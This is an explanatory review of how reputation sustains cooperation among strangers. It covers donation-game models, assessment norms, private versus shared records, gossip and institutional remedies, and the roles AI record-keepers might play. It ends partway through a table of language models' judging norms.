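# Reputation Tracking by AI and the Stability of Cooperation at Scale

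## How reputation can sustain cooperation among strangers

A reputation is what other people believe about someone's past conduct, and people rely on it when they deal with strangers. Theorists call cooperation "indirect reciprocity" when it lasts because people who help others gain a reputation that leads third parties to help them. For most of history, people kept track of reputations through memory and gossip. AI systems can now record, judge and share the reputations of very many people and AI agents at once. This might make cooperation more stable, but it might also make cooperation depend on records that fail easily, that cheats can falsify, or that shut out people who did nothing wrong.

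Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested the effect of reputation in an online community of 5.5 million people who provide one another with a free service when they travel. The service benefits the traveller but burdens the provider, and the two need never meet again. The experimenters created traveller profiles that differed only in whether they carried references from people the traveller had served. Half did. Members accepted 28.1% of the requests from travellers with a history of helping and 12.9% of the others. The sample is small, at 189 requests, and the site's webmaster removed the profiles after a while, but the gap survived controls for the traveller's sex and nationality. Members who had received a lot of help were no more likely to accept a request.

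### Why repayment between two people is not enough

The older explanation of why unrelated people cooperate is direct reciprocity, in which you help me and later I help you. Its best-known strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. This works well when two people expect to meet again and can remember their last encounter.

Large groups remove both conditions. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* lists the obstacles as limited memory, the chance of misreading a partner's behaviour, and a natural limit on how many partners anyone can have. A village of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, each with its own history to track. A population of a million contains about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them have no shared history, so neither person has anything to repay.

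Reputation replaces the history of each pair with one record per person. A million people then need only a million records, and a donor can act on the experience of others without having met the recipient. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes direct reciprocity as relying on an individual's memory and indirect reciprocity as relying on the collective memory of a group. For reputation to work, somebody has to see the act, judge the person by it, and tell the others, and it fails when one of these steps goes wrong.

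### The donation game and the basic condition

Theorists study cooperation among strangers with the donation game. Two people meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or can refuse, which leaves both as they were. Helping makes the pair better off overall but the donor worse off. If they play only once and nobody else hears about it, a selfish donor refuses. A player who always refuses is called a defector.

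Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player a public score that starts at zero, rises by one with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal. One simulation had 100 players with different strategies, who left offspring in proportion to their earnings. Each act of help gave the recipient b = 1 and took c = 0.1 from the donor. Players averaged only 2.5 interactions per generation, so direct repayment could play no part. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or better. Players who use this kind of strategy are called discriminators, because they help those in good standing and refuse those in bad standing.

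When can discriminators hold out against defectors? Suppose that nearly everybody is a discriminator, that standing is simply good or bad, and that discriminators treat people they know nothing about as good. Let q be the probability that a donor recognises a defector. Now follow one player through a pair of meetings, one as donor and one as recipient. A discriminator pays c in one meeting and receives b in the other, and so earns b − c. A rare defector pays nothing, and receives b only when the donor fails to recognise the threat, which comes to b(1 − q). Discriminators do better when

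b − c > b(1 − q), that is, when q > c/b.

For discriminators to earn more than defectors, the chance of knowing a person's reputation has to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. If a favour has benefit b = 5 and cost c = 1, this threshold is 0.2. When donors recognise half of all defectors, a discriminator earns 4 and a defector 2.5. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the threshold rises to two thirds, and recognising half of all defectors is no longer enough, because the discriminator earns 0.5 and the defector 0.75. The higher a favour's cost relative to its benefit, the more defectors the record has to identify.

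That calculation ignores the time it takes to expose a defector. A new defector keeps a clean reputation until their first turn as donor. Nowak and Sigmund therefore also require the average number of rounds in a player's life to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With perfect information and c = 1, this threshold is 1.5 rounds when b = 5 and 5 rounds when b = 1.5. If q falls to 0.8 in the second case, the threshold rises to 11 rounds. A defector who can change names can choose how few rounds to play under each one.

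Group size affects cooperation through q. In another set of simulations, Nowak and Sigmund let only about ten randomly chosen players see each interaction, regardless of group size. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Cooperation fell because the ten observers were a smaller share of the larger groups, not because the players had changed. A machine able to watch everybody might close this gap in observation.

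### The flaw in image scoring

Every model of this kind needs an assessment norm, the rule by which an observer decides whether an act makes the donor good or bad. Nowak and Sigmund used image scoring, under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad. The problem is that a discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses standing, even though such refusals are what keep defectors out.

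Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) explain in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* that a single mistake can start a chain of refusals. If Anna means to help someone and fails, she gets a bad reputation, so Ben refuses to help her. That gives Ben a bad reputation, so Carla refuses to help him, and so on until cooperation collapses. An equation in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, who helps people in good standing and refuses those in bad standing, and that 1% of intended acts of help fail and 1% of observers' verdicts are wrong. The share of people in good standing then settles at about 34% under image scoring, which penalises any refusal, and at about 98% if observers do not penalise people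 for refusing those in bad standing.

Image scoring has a deeper problem that better information does not fix. It rewards helping equally, whoever receives the help. If a good reputation is worth the cost c of helping a good recipient, it is also worth the cost of helping a known cheat. A self-interested player therefore never has a reason both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones. The condition q > c/b holds, but it covers only discriminators playing against defectors when no one makes mistakes.

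*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) offers one way around this. In its model, donors choose whom in their group to help, so they can avoid defectors without refusing anyone assigned to them. Cooperation came close to its maximum, whereas random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection. If people cannot choose their partners, the norm has to change instead.

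### Four norms and the leading eight

The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a remedy in 1986, now called simple standing, in which people begin in good standing and lose it only by failing to help somebody who is also in good standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, proposed a stricter norm, under which helping a bad person is also a bad act. Shunning is harsher still, because any dealing with a bad person, even refusing to help, makes the donor bad. All four norms judge conduct towards people in good standing the same way, but they differ on conduct towards everyone else.

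| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good person | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad person | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad person | bad | good | good | bad |

Simple standing and stern judging belong to the leading eight, a family of norms identified by the theorists Ohtsuki and Iwasa. These norms keep a population almost fully cooperative when errors are rare, and a small group of players cannot do better by acting differently. Under all eight, as Glynatsi and colleagues describe them, good people help each other and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad. A good person can refuse a bad one without penalty, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good one. The norms differ in the three remaining situations,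 all of which involve a recipient in bad standing. Each has two possible verdicts, which gives eight variants. Image scoring and shunning are not among them, because under both a good person who refuses a bad one becomes bad.

How much error can such norms take? For simple standing and stern judging Glynatsi and colleagues give an exact answer, on the assumption that everybody consults one shared record. Let m be the chance that a verdict comes out wrong, e the chance that an intended act of help fails, and d the chance that a refusal passes for help. Cooperation is stable when

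b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

With all three errors at 1%, the benefit need only be 1.04 times the cost to sustain cooperation. This rises to 1.23 times at 5% each and 1.54 times at 10% each. Cooperation easily survives these error rates when a favour is worth five times its cost, but fails somewhere between 5% and 10% when it is worth one and a half times its cost. If the first two errors are zero, the formula becomes 1 − d > c/b. This is the 1998 condition with q replaced by 1 − d, the chance that a refusal is recorded as a refusal, so a defector who can disguise their conduct does the same harm as one nobody has heard of.

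People do not seem to follow the norms that theorists recommend. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reviews the laboratory evidence. In an experiment with Swiss students, a donor could give up 2 francs so that another player received 4, knowing that this player could never repay the favour. In seven of eight groups, the players who received money had better scores on average than those who received none. This result fits image scoring and standing equally well, so in a later experiment one player in each group had secret instructions always to refuse to give. Under a standing norm, others should not be penalised for refusing to give to this player, but they were penalised nearly as often as image scoring predicts. They apparently expected this, since they compensated by giving more to everyone else.

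Milinski's explanation is that standing demands too much information. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know the standing of the person refused, which depends on whether that person's own last refusal was justified, and so on. If one encounter in this chain is missing, the observer cannot judge the refusal. By contrast, a few missing encounters would not make a running score of +15 negative. If Milinski is right, people use a worse norm because they cannot remember enough to apply a better one, and a machine with a complete archive could remove that limit. The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. Telling players more about the context of earlier refusals had no obvious effect on their choices, perhaps because they had already watched every interaction.

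### What stability means

Cooperation is stable to the extent that it resists invasion by other strategies and recovers from errors. Three quantities measure this stability, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

The usual test of a cooperative strategy is whether it resists invasion. Defectors are the obvious invaders, but unconditional helpers, who help everybody regardless of record, can also undermine cooperation. When everyone is in good standing, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically and earn the same, so the number of unconditional helpers can drift upwards by chance. Defectors can exploit these helpers however bad their own records are. If discriminators make up a share x of the population, an exposed defector earns b(1 − qx) per pair of meetings, while everybody else earns b − c. Over long lives, defectors can therefore invade once x falls below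 c/(bq). With perfect information, this threshold is one fifth of the population when b = 5 and c = 1, and two thirds when b = 1.5 and c = 1. In long simulations, Nowak and Sigmund saw endless cycles in which discriminators push out defectors, unconditional helpers reduce the discriminators' share, and defectors return.

Frequent attempts at cheating can help sustain cooperation, as Nowak and Sigmund showed in a model where lives last only two rounds. With perfect information, b = 5 and c = 1, a population with more than 40% discriminators repels defectors at once. Between 25% and 40%, defectors spread for a while at the expense of unconditional helpers, then die out and leave more discriminators than before. Below 25%, defectors take over. Cooperation is therefore at risk after a long period without cheating, when the share of discriminators may have fallen below 25%.

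The leading eight strategies prevent this drift toward unconditional helping. Occasional errors always leave a few people in bad standing, and a discriminator can refuse to help them, which saves the cost c without harming the discriminator's reputation. An unconditional helper incurs that cost and, under stern judging, also gets a bad reputation for helping them.

When people meet in pairs and consult a shared record, the population can recover from errors, because the share of people in good standing settles at the same level from any start, even one where almost everyone is in bad standing. Populations that interact in groups may not recover. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied a game in which several players choose whether to contribute to a common pot, which then grows and is split equally among them. In the three-player version,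 they found 128 combinations of norm and strategy that kept cooperation high even when the pot grew very little. In all of them, players contribute when every co-player is good and hold back when exactly one is bad. But in 12 of the 128, the share of good players can settle at either of two levels, one where most are good and another where almost everyone is bad, with a tipping point in between. If errors push a population past that point, cooperation collapses, and returning the error rate to its old level may not restore it.

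The last quantity is the long-run share of meetings in which the donor helps. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) computed it in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* for simulated populations of 100 whose members copy strategies that earn higher payoffs. With b five times c, errors of 1% and a shared record, donors helped in about 96% of meetings under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Stern judging and simple standing differ by about 20 percentage points even though they have identical thresholds for resisting invasion. Glynatsi and colleagues found that a player loses more by deviating from stern judging than from simple standing, which may partly explain the gap.

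These figures are for populations in which everyone applies the same norm. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that in experiments, norms vary from person to person.

### Brittleness, manipulation and exclusion

Reputation systems fail in different ways, which need different repairs. One is brittleness, where a system works well under expected conditions but collapses after a small change or a single fault. The group games with a tipping point are brittle, and can collapse even if nobody cheats. The same is true of a pairwise system close to its threshold, such as one where the benefit is 1.5 times the cost and the error rate is rising from 5% towards 10%.

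Manipulation means changing a reputation without changing the conduct it is meant to reflect. A defector may claim to have helped when it refused, buy praise, or spread lies about a rival. One party may also run many false identities to create or destroy a reputation, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In the formula above, these tactics raise d. The models treat d as a fixed rate of accidental errors, but a manipulator looks for weaknesses and exploits them repeatedly, so an error rate measured when no one is attacking is a poor guide to the rate under attack.

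Exclusion is the lasting refusal of cooperation to people who would cooperate, because their record is wrong, thin, old or misread. It can occur in a system that looks healthy on every measure of stability. In the model population where 98% are in good standing, the other 2% are different people from week to week, because errors are random and a single good act towards someone in good standing restores a person's own standing. If a real record makes the same mistake about the same people every time, the average is still 98%, but those people remain excluded.

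Rules that make cooperation more stable can also make it harder for people with bad reputations to recover. Glynatsi and colleagues show that a good reputation is worth more when a bad one takes longer to lose, which gives people a stronger reason to behave well. Under the leading-eight norm that tolerates the widest range of errors, a person with a bad reputation who meets someone else with a bad reputation keeps their own, whatever they do. This helps deter cheats, but it is hard on people who were labelled bad by mistake. The theory is more encouraging for newcomers. Nowak and Sigmund report that wherever indirect reciprocity works, discriminators who give unknown people the benefit of the doubt outcompete those who do not.

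### Where AI comes in, and the case for hope

An AI system can take four roles. As an observer, it records what people did, which affects q and d. As a judge, it applies an assessment norm to decide whether an act was good or bad. As a broadcaster, it passes the verdict to those who will act on it, and largely determines whether they consult one shared record or each rely on their own private opinions of others. As a partner, it plays the game itself, giving or refusing help on its own behalf or somebody else's. One company's software may fill all four roles, leaving no outsider in a position to catch a mistake in any of them.

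The hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. AI sees more. A system that watches millions of dealings can keep q above c/b in populations where ten witnesses would be lost in the crowd.
2. AI forgets less. With a full history it can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, and so apply norms such as simple standing that overtax human memory.
3. AI tells everyone the same. A shared record spares people the disagreements between observers that undo several of the best norms, and the strongest results about the leading eight assume one.
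4. Therefore discriminators can hold out against defectors, and mistakes can heal, at a scale that gossip never reached.

This reasoning holds if AI sees more and forgets less, but both premises have weaknesses. The first is vulnerable to manipulation. Only the recognition of real defectors counts towards q, so a system that takes in millions of faked reviews or staged transactions has more data but a lower q. The second creates a risk of exclusion, because a perfect archive keeps false and outdated entries along with true ones. In the models, people can recover only because a new act replaces the old verdict.

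Reputation systems become brittle when AI gives everyone the same information about a person. If a thousand people form their own opinions and one of them misjudges somebody, that person can still turn to the other 999. But if they all consult the same record or model, a mistake in it can mislead all of them at once.

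## Models in which everyone keeps a private opinion

A shared record works as if a central authority decided each donor's new reputation and everyone adopted it, as *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains. In village gossip, people see different acts and may judge the same act differently. Models of private opinions therefore give each person a separate list of who is good and who is bad. Some of the norms that do best with a shared record do worst in these models.

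### How one mistaken opinion spreads

Under stern judging, people should help the good and refuse the bad. In one example, everyone in a group uses this rule and starts with a good opinion of everyone else.

1. Ben helps somebody. Anna misreads what happened and now thinks Ben is bad. The others still think he is good.
2. Anna gets a chance to help Ben and refuses. By her own lights this is the right thing to do.
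3. Carla saw the refusal. She thinks Ben is good, so in her eyes Anna has refused a good person, and Carla now thinks Anna is bad.
4. Carla refuses Anna. Those who share Carla's view of Anna approve. Anna, and anyone who missed her refusal of Ben, think Carla has wronged a good person.
5. David helps Carla. Those who think well of Carla now think well of David, and the rest think he has helped a bad person.

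In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) trace the first three steps in a group of three people. Anna makes the only mistake. Everyone then applies the norm correctly to what they believe, but the group still ends up divided over Anna, Carla and David.

With a shared record, Anna's mistake would have done less damage. Everyone would have thought Ben was bad, so they would have approved when Anna refused to help him. The mistake would have been unfair to Ben for a while, but he could have restored his reputation by helping the next good person he met, and no one else's reputation would have suffered.

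### Why stern judging ends at one half

To calculate where this process leads, let g be the share of people whom a typical observer thinks good, and let e now be the chance that an observer's verdict is wrong, which was m in the formula for a shared record. In this calculation, everyone is a discriminator, and everyone who means to help succeeds.

Under stern judging, an observer approves if the donor's act fits the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Since the donor acts on her own opinion, the observer approves exactly when the two of them agree about the recipient. If their opinions are independent, both think the recipient good with probability g², and both think the recipient bad with probability (1 − g)². An error reverses the verdict with probability e, which gives

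g = (1 − 2e)(g² + (1 − g)²) + e.

If we write g as 1/2 + x, the chance of agreement becomes 1/2 + 2x², and the equation simplifies to x = 2(1 − 2e)x². The solutions are x = 0 and x = 1/(2(1 − 2e)). When e is between 0 and 1/2, the second solution is larger than 1/2, which would put g above 1. So g must be 1/2, however small the error rate. With a shared record, the donor and the observer always agree about the recipient, so the second bracket equals 1 and g = 1 − e.

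With e = 0.01, 99% of people stay in good standing under a shared record, compared with 50% under private opinions. If everyone starts out good in everyone's eyes and all opinions are updated once per round, the share seen as good falls quickly: 99%, 97%, 93%, 87%, 77%, 64%, 54%, 50%. Early on, each disagreement about a recipient produces roughly two new ones about donors, because donors who disagree with an observer about the recipient lose standing with that observer whether they help or refuse.

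When discriminators look good to only half the population, a reputation carries no information, because defectors look good to half the population too. Half of the people a defector refuses to help are people the observer thinks are bad. With b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 2 per pair of meetings and a rare defector earns 2.5. With a shared record and the same 1% of wrong verdicts, the discriminator earns 3.96 and the defector 0.10.

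The derivation assumes that people's opinions of Ben are independent of one another, which is true if every act has a single witness. If everybody watches the same acts, opinions have a common cause and may stay correlated. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki let everybody watch every act and still got one half for stern judging, because the correlation fades by itself, but shared observation matters a great deal for simple standing.

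### Which of the leading eight survive

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested all eight norms in simulations of this kind. In a population of 50, each person saw a given act with probability 0.9 and misread it with probability 0.05. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Each norm competed with unconditional helpers and with defectors, and people tended to copy whoever earned more.

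Four of the eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging, were in use less than 1% of the time, and defectors dominated the population almost throughout. Under these four norms, refusing to help a bad person counts as good even when the refuser is also bad. Defectors can therefore earn good reputations by refusing to help one another, which makes them hard to drive out once they are common. In a population split equally among defectors, unconditional helpers and followers of the norm, followers of simple standing considered 31% of defectors good, and followers of stern judging considered 50% good.

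The exception was consistent standing, which resembles stern judging except when two people in bad standing meet. In that case, helping is the right choice and restores the donor's reputation. The population followed consistent standing 89% of the time. But when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observation, average cooperation under this rule rarely rose above 65%.

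Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked the narrower question of whether a norm that a large population already follows can resist invasion. They first compared all 16 norms that look only at the donor's act and the recipient's standing. Three could resist every rival. Under one, everybody is judged bad, so nobody helps. Another, shunning, resists invasion only in a narrow range of conditions, and people cooperate about as rarely as they make errors. The third is simple standing, under which people help in about 1 − 2e of meetings, where e is the error rate, or 98% when e is 0.01. Stern judging could be invaded at every error rate and every ratio of benefit to cost.

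A later analysis by Fujimoto and Ohtsuki covers all of the leading eight (L1 to L8) and sorts them by how an observer judges a good person who helps a bad one.

| Norm | Share of time in use, Hilbe and colleagues | Cooperation when errors are rare, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki | Resists helpers and defectors when |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | nearly complete | b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| L2, consistent standing | 89.1% | about 80% | b/c is in a wider range |
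| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | nearly complete | b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| L4 | 0.1% | nearly complete | b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| L5 | 0.5% | about 80% | b/c is in a wider range |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0% | one half | never |
| L7, staying | 24.4% | nearly complete | b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| L8, judging | 50.0%, without cooperation | below one half | b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, a good person who helps a bad one stays good, which keeps disagreements from spreading. Suppose that two observers disagree about Ben, and David, whom both think good, helps him. One sees David help a good person and the other sees him help a bad person, but both conclude that David is good. Under L2 and L5, they would come to disagree about David too, but the damage is limited because a bad person who helps anybody becomes good in everyone's eyes. L6 and L8 have neither of these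 safeguards.

The leniency that stops the cascade also protects unconditional helpers, which is why the first group of norms fails when b/c exceeds 2. Under simple standing with a 1% error rate, 98% of observers think well of a typical discriminator, who helps in 98% of meetings. An unconditional helper always helps and never has to justify a refusal, so 99% of observers think well of that person. Compared with the discriminator, the helper has an extra cost of 2% of c and an extra income of 1% of b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the helper earns 3.95 and the discriminator 3.92, so discriminators lose ground, and defectors can later exploit the helpers. With b = 1.5, the discriminator earns more. A more valuable favour therefore can make discriminators easier to displace when opinions are private, whereas it makes cooperation safer under a shared record.

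Simple standing does badly in one set of studies and well in the other. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to method. They tested whether a small group of invaders does better than the residents of a very large population, while Hilbe and colleagues measured how often a strategy takes over a small population when chance affects the outcome. A norm also does worse on the second test if it fails to return after defectors have taken over. In addition, the main simulations by Hilbe and colleagues used a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5, which is outside the range in which simple standing is stable when errors are rare. Stern judging, which did best in the shared-record simulations by Pires and colleagues, fails both tests.

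### Agreement is what counts

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) explains these scattered results with one quantity, the probability that Anna thinks Ben is good given that Carla does. This probability is 1 when everyone shares a record and g, the chance that any given person thinks Ben is good, when opinions are independent. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and the higher the probability, the wider the range of benefits and costs in which discriminators are stable.

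When people's opinions are completely independent of one another, no cooperative norm is stable, because a donor's opinion of the recipient does not help predict how a witness will judge the act. The donor therefore cannot improve her reputation by choosing whom to help, only by changing how often she helps. If the gain in reputation is worth more to her than what she gives up by helping, she does best to help everyone, and otherwise nobody.

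The two best-known norms, simple standing and stern judging, lead to opposite best policies when everyone keeps a private opinion. With an error rate of 2% and one witness per act, 87.5% of people are in good standing under simple standing, and helping raises the chance that a witness thinks well of the donor by 84 percentage points. Helping everyone is then the best policy whenever the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) exceeds 1.19, but defectors can invade a population of unconditional helpers. Under stern judging, helping does not raise the donor's standing, so the best policy is to refuse everyone. If everybody watches the same acts, the chance that a second observer shares a good opinion rises to about 98% under simple standing, which is enough for stability at low b/c, but stays at 50% under stern judging.

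Murase and Hilbe's proof compares a norm with invaders who act differently but judge others the same way, so agreement is necessary for this kind of stability but may not be sufficient. The proof also leaves open whether a mixture of strategies, such as simple standing alongside unconditional helping, could last.

Their result holds however people come to agree, whether by watching the same event, talking to one another, or consulting a public institution. An AI record-keeper would be another source of agreement, so the same mathematics applies directly. The model does not cover whether people would adopt the AI's verdicts, which is an empirical question.

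### How much gossip is enough

Theorists used to justify the shared record by saying that gossip travels fast. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip a shared record would require in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. In their model, everyone first forms an opinion of everyone else from one randomly chosen act. People then gossip in one of two ways. They either repeatedly ask a random peer about each person and adopt the peer's view, or consult a single source, a member of the population chosen anew each time.

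The single source is the easier case. Let p be the chance that somebody replaces their own opinion of a given person with the source's. Two people are certain to agree if both consulted the source, which happens with probability p². The share of disagreements therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − p², and the equation for stern judging becomes

g = (1 − 2e)[1 − 2g(1 − g)(1 − p²)] + e.

This gives one half again when p = 0 and 1 − e when p = 1. Discriminators can hold out against defectors once p passes a threshold. For e = 0.01 and no failed attempts to help, the threshold is about 32% when b/c is 5 and about 59% when b/c is 1.5. It rises with more errors and falls with more valuable favours, but it never reaches zero, so a token amount of gossip is not enough.

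Cooperation can still be limited past the threshold. At b/c = 5 and p = 32%, discriminators resist defectors but help one another in only 56% of meetings. Raising that rate to 90% would require people to take the source's word 70% of the time.

Gossip among peers leads to the same equation, with 1 − p² replaced by exp(−τ), where τ is the number of rounds of gossip divided by the population size. In each round, everyone asks one peer about every other person. At b/c = 5 the threshold is τ = 0.11, which is 11 rounds in a group of 100 and about 109,000 rounds in a population of a million, all before the next batch of observations comes in. If people consult a single source instead, the share who must do so is the same in both populations.

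This is the best argument that the theory offers for a central record at scale. Real gossip is somewhat more effective than the argument assumes, since people seek out well-informed acquaintances instead of asking at random, but this seems unlikely to close a gap of this size. An AI system that answers questions about strangers would be the single source. Applying the model to such a system is still an inference, because the source in the model is an ordinary member who makes independent errors and is replaced by another member in the next period. If one AI system answers every time and always misjudges the same kind of person, the error persists because no other source takes over.

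Reports can also get distorted as gossip spreads. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, each retelling has a small chance of turning a good report into a bad one, or the reverse. If both errors are equally common, the population needs more gossip to keep cooperation stable. Even with unlimited gossip, cooperation then requires a higher ratio of benefit to cost than it would with a shared record free of such errors.

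If errors in gossip tend to turn bad reports into good ones, stern judging needs less gossip, because people come to agree that most others are good. A slight bias toward turning good reports into bad ones does harm. But when retelling is very noisy, a strong bias of this kind is better for cooperation than a slight one, and a strong bias in either direction can reduce the gossip required to less than perfectly accurate retelling would need. Bias helps in these cases by making people agree, even if what they agree on is false.

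An AI record that is consistently biased in one direction may stabilize cooperation on average while misjudging many individuals, so a high rate of cooperation is poor evidence that the record is accurate. The model also applies the same bias to reports about everyone, so it does not cover a rival who spreads lies about one particular person, which is the form manipulation usually takes.

### Judging from several acts

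People who can observe a lot of one another's conduct may be able to sustain cooperation without gossip or a central source if they judge each person from several acts instead of one and forgive an occasional act that looks bad. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) study this case in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*.

In the simplest version, an observer looks at two separate things a person did and thinks the person bad only if both look bad. Suppose that everybody uses stern judging, e is 0.01, and 99% of people are currently in good standing. Any one act by a discriminator then looks bad with a probability of about 2.9%, because of errors and disagreements about the recipient. An observer who judges from one act will think 2.9% of people bad, up from 1%, which starts the cascade. An observer who judges from two will think only 0.09% bad,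 because two independent errors or disagreements must coincide. Disagreement then shrinks each round, and the share in good standing settles at about 99.99%, even though the observers never communicate.

Defectors gain little from this leniency. Almost all their refusals look bad, and only about 2% of observers see an act that looks good. Occasional cheaters do better. With b = 5 and c = 1, a person who refuses one request in ten at random looks bad on both acts only about 1.2% of the time and earns 4.04 per pair of meetings, compared with 4.00 for an honest discriminator. So forgiveness repairs the disagreements but gives occasional cheaters a small advantage. Looking at more acts would reduce that advantage, because a habit of refusing one request in ten becomes visible in a longer record.

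Another option is to score reputations numerically instead of only as good or bad, so that one misread act need not turn a good reputation into a bad one. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*.

These remedies suggest that AI could instead give each person more evidence about a stranger and leave the verdict to them, which would preserve the variety of opinion that a single record removes. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the two acts are independent pieces of evidence. If both reach the observer through the same faulty feed, the chance of two mishaps rises from 2.9% squared to perhaps nearly 2.9%, which would remove the benefit of looking twice.

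### A central institution paid for by a tax

The remaining remedy is to bring back the central authority and work out who pays for it. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models this authority as an institution with one or more members. Each member judges a person from one randomly chosen act, using the institution's own record of the recipient. If enough members approve, the institution announces that the person is good, and everyone goes by the announcement. The institution's only power is to settle what people think, and it cannot fine or imprison anybody. The paper gives credit scores and aggregated customer ratings as modern examples of such public information.

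Under stern judging, defectors take over and everybody earns nothing when opinions are private, whereas everybody earns (b − c)(1 − e) with a one-member institution. The highest tax a rational person would accept to fund the institution is the whole difference, which is 3.96 per round for b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.01. Other norms would give a lower maximum, because stern judging is the norm that needs an institution most. In Kessinger and Plotkin's own extension, small groups already agree internally and cooperate to some extent without a central authority, so they would gain less from one and pay less for it.

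Each person would prefer that others paid the tax. The institution can deter evasion by checking people and announcing that anyone it catches is bad, leaving the rest of the population to punish them. For people who otherwise cooperate, evasion is unprofitable if the chance of being caught in a round is greater than the tax as a share of the ceiling. If the tax is a tenth of the ceiling, the institution must therefore catch more than a tenth of evaders per round.

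Bribery is the greater danger because it lets a defector buy a good reputation instead of earning it. In the model, audits of the institution's members deter bribery. A member caught taking a bribe loses the job and its salary, so the smallest bribe worth taking is the salary multiplied by the chance of an audit.

Consider a population of 1,000 with a one-member institution, the payoffs used above, and a tax of one tenth of the ceiling, or 0.396 per person. The salary is 396 per round. An honest taxpayer earns 3.96 minus the tax, which is 3.56. A defector who bribes in every round has a perfect reputation and receives 5, but pays a bribe of 396 times the chance of an audit. The honest taxpayer earns more if that chance is above 0.36%, or about one audit in 276 rounds. If the tax falls to a hundredth of the ceiling, the salary falls to 39.6, so a smaller bribe is enough and the institution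 needs an audit about every 37 rounds.

An institution is harder to bribe in a larger population, because a single briber has to outbid a salary that everyone contributes to. In a population of a million, the salary is a thousand times larger, and one audit in 276,000 rounds would be enough.

A more careful cheat pays a bribe only after the institution has caught them evading the tax. A higher tax makes both honesty and bribes more expensive. Which effect is stronger against these cheats depends on the chance of catching an evader multiplied by the chance of an audit and the size of the population. A higher tax makes cooperation safer if this product is above 1 and more fragile if it is below 1.

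The first half of this model applies fairly well to an AI record-keeper. An AI system that announces one verdict per person provides the same agreement, and the calculation of agreement's value does not depend on who or what judges. Agreement also has the same drawback, which is that one error reaches every decision-maker.

The results on bribery are much harder to apply to AI because they assume human officials who fear losing a salary. Software has no salary, so the relevant official would be the company that runs it, and that company's income might come from the people it rates rather than from a tax on everyone. A cheat might also bypass the officials and feed the system false evidence. In the model, corrupting the record becomes more expensive as the population grows, because the salary at risk grows too. But the cost of a fake review or a staged transaction doesn't depend on how many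 people rely on the record, while the reward for deceiving them all at once grows with their number.

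## Language models as judges and partners in simulated human populations

Theorists who model reputation choose an assessment norm and work out its consequences. A record-keeper built on a language model would apply a norm that nobody chose for that purpose. Pires and colleagues measured the norms of 21 language models, then simulated populations in which everyone accepts one model's judgments. Two of these researchers have also modelled a machine that itself gives or refuses help.

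### From one-word answers to a norm

Each prompt describes two people the model supposedly knows, a donor and a recipient. It gives the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and says whether the donor helped. The model must then call the donor good or bad in one word. Five wordings, nine contexts, two actions, two earlier opinions and 240 ordered pairs of names make 43,200 prompts. Some contexts give no reason for the request, while others mention money for food and state what the help costs and how much more it is worth.

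An answer of "good" scores 1 and "bad" scores 0. Averaging the 10,800 answers for each combination of action and recipient gives the chances that the model approves of helping a good person, refusing a good person, helping a bad person and refusing a bad person. In that order, image scoring is 1, 0, 1, 0, simple standing is 1, 0, 1, 1, shunning is 1, 0, 0, 0 and stern judging is 1, 0, 0, 1. (The preprint's methods section mistakenly gives the numbers for shunning under stern judging.) The table shows these chances as percentages for eight of the models.

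| Model | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 100 | 0 | 96 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100 | 20 | 100 | 69 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 100 | 3 | 84 | 68 |
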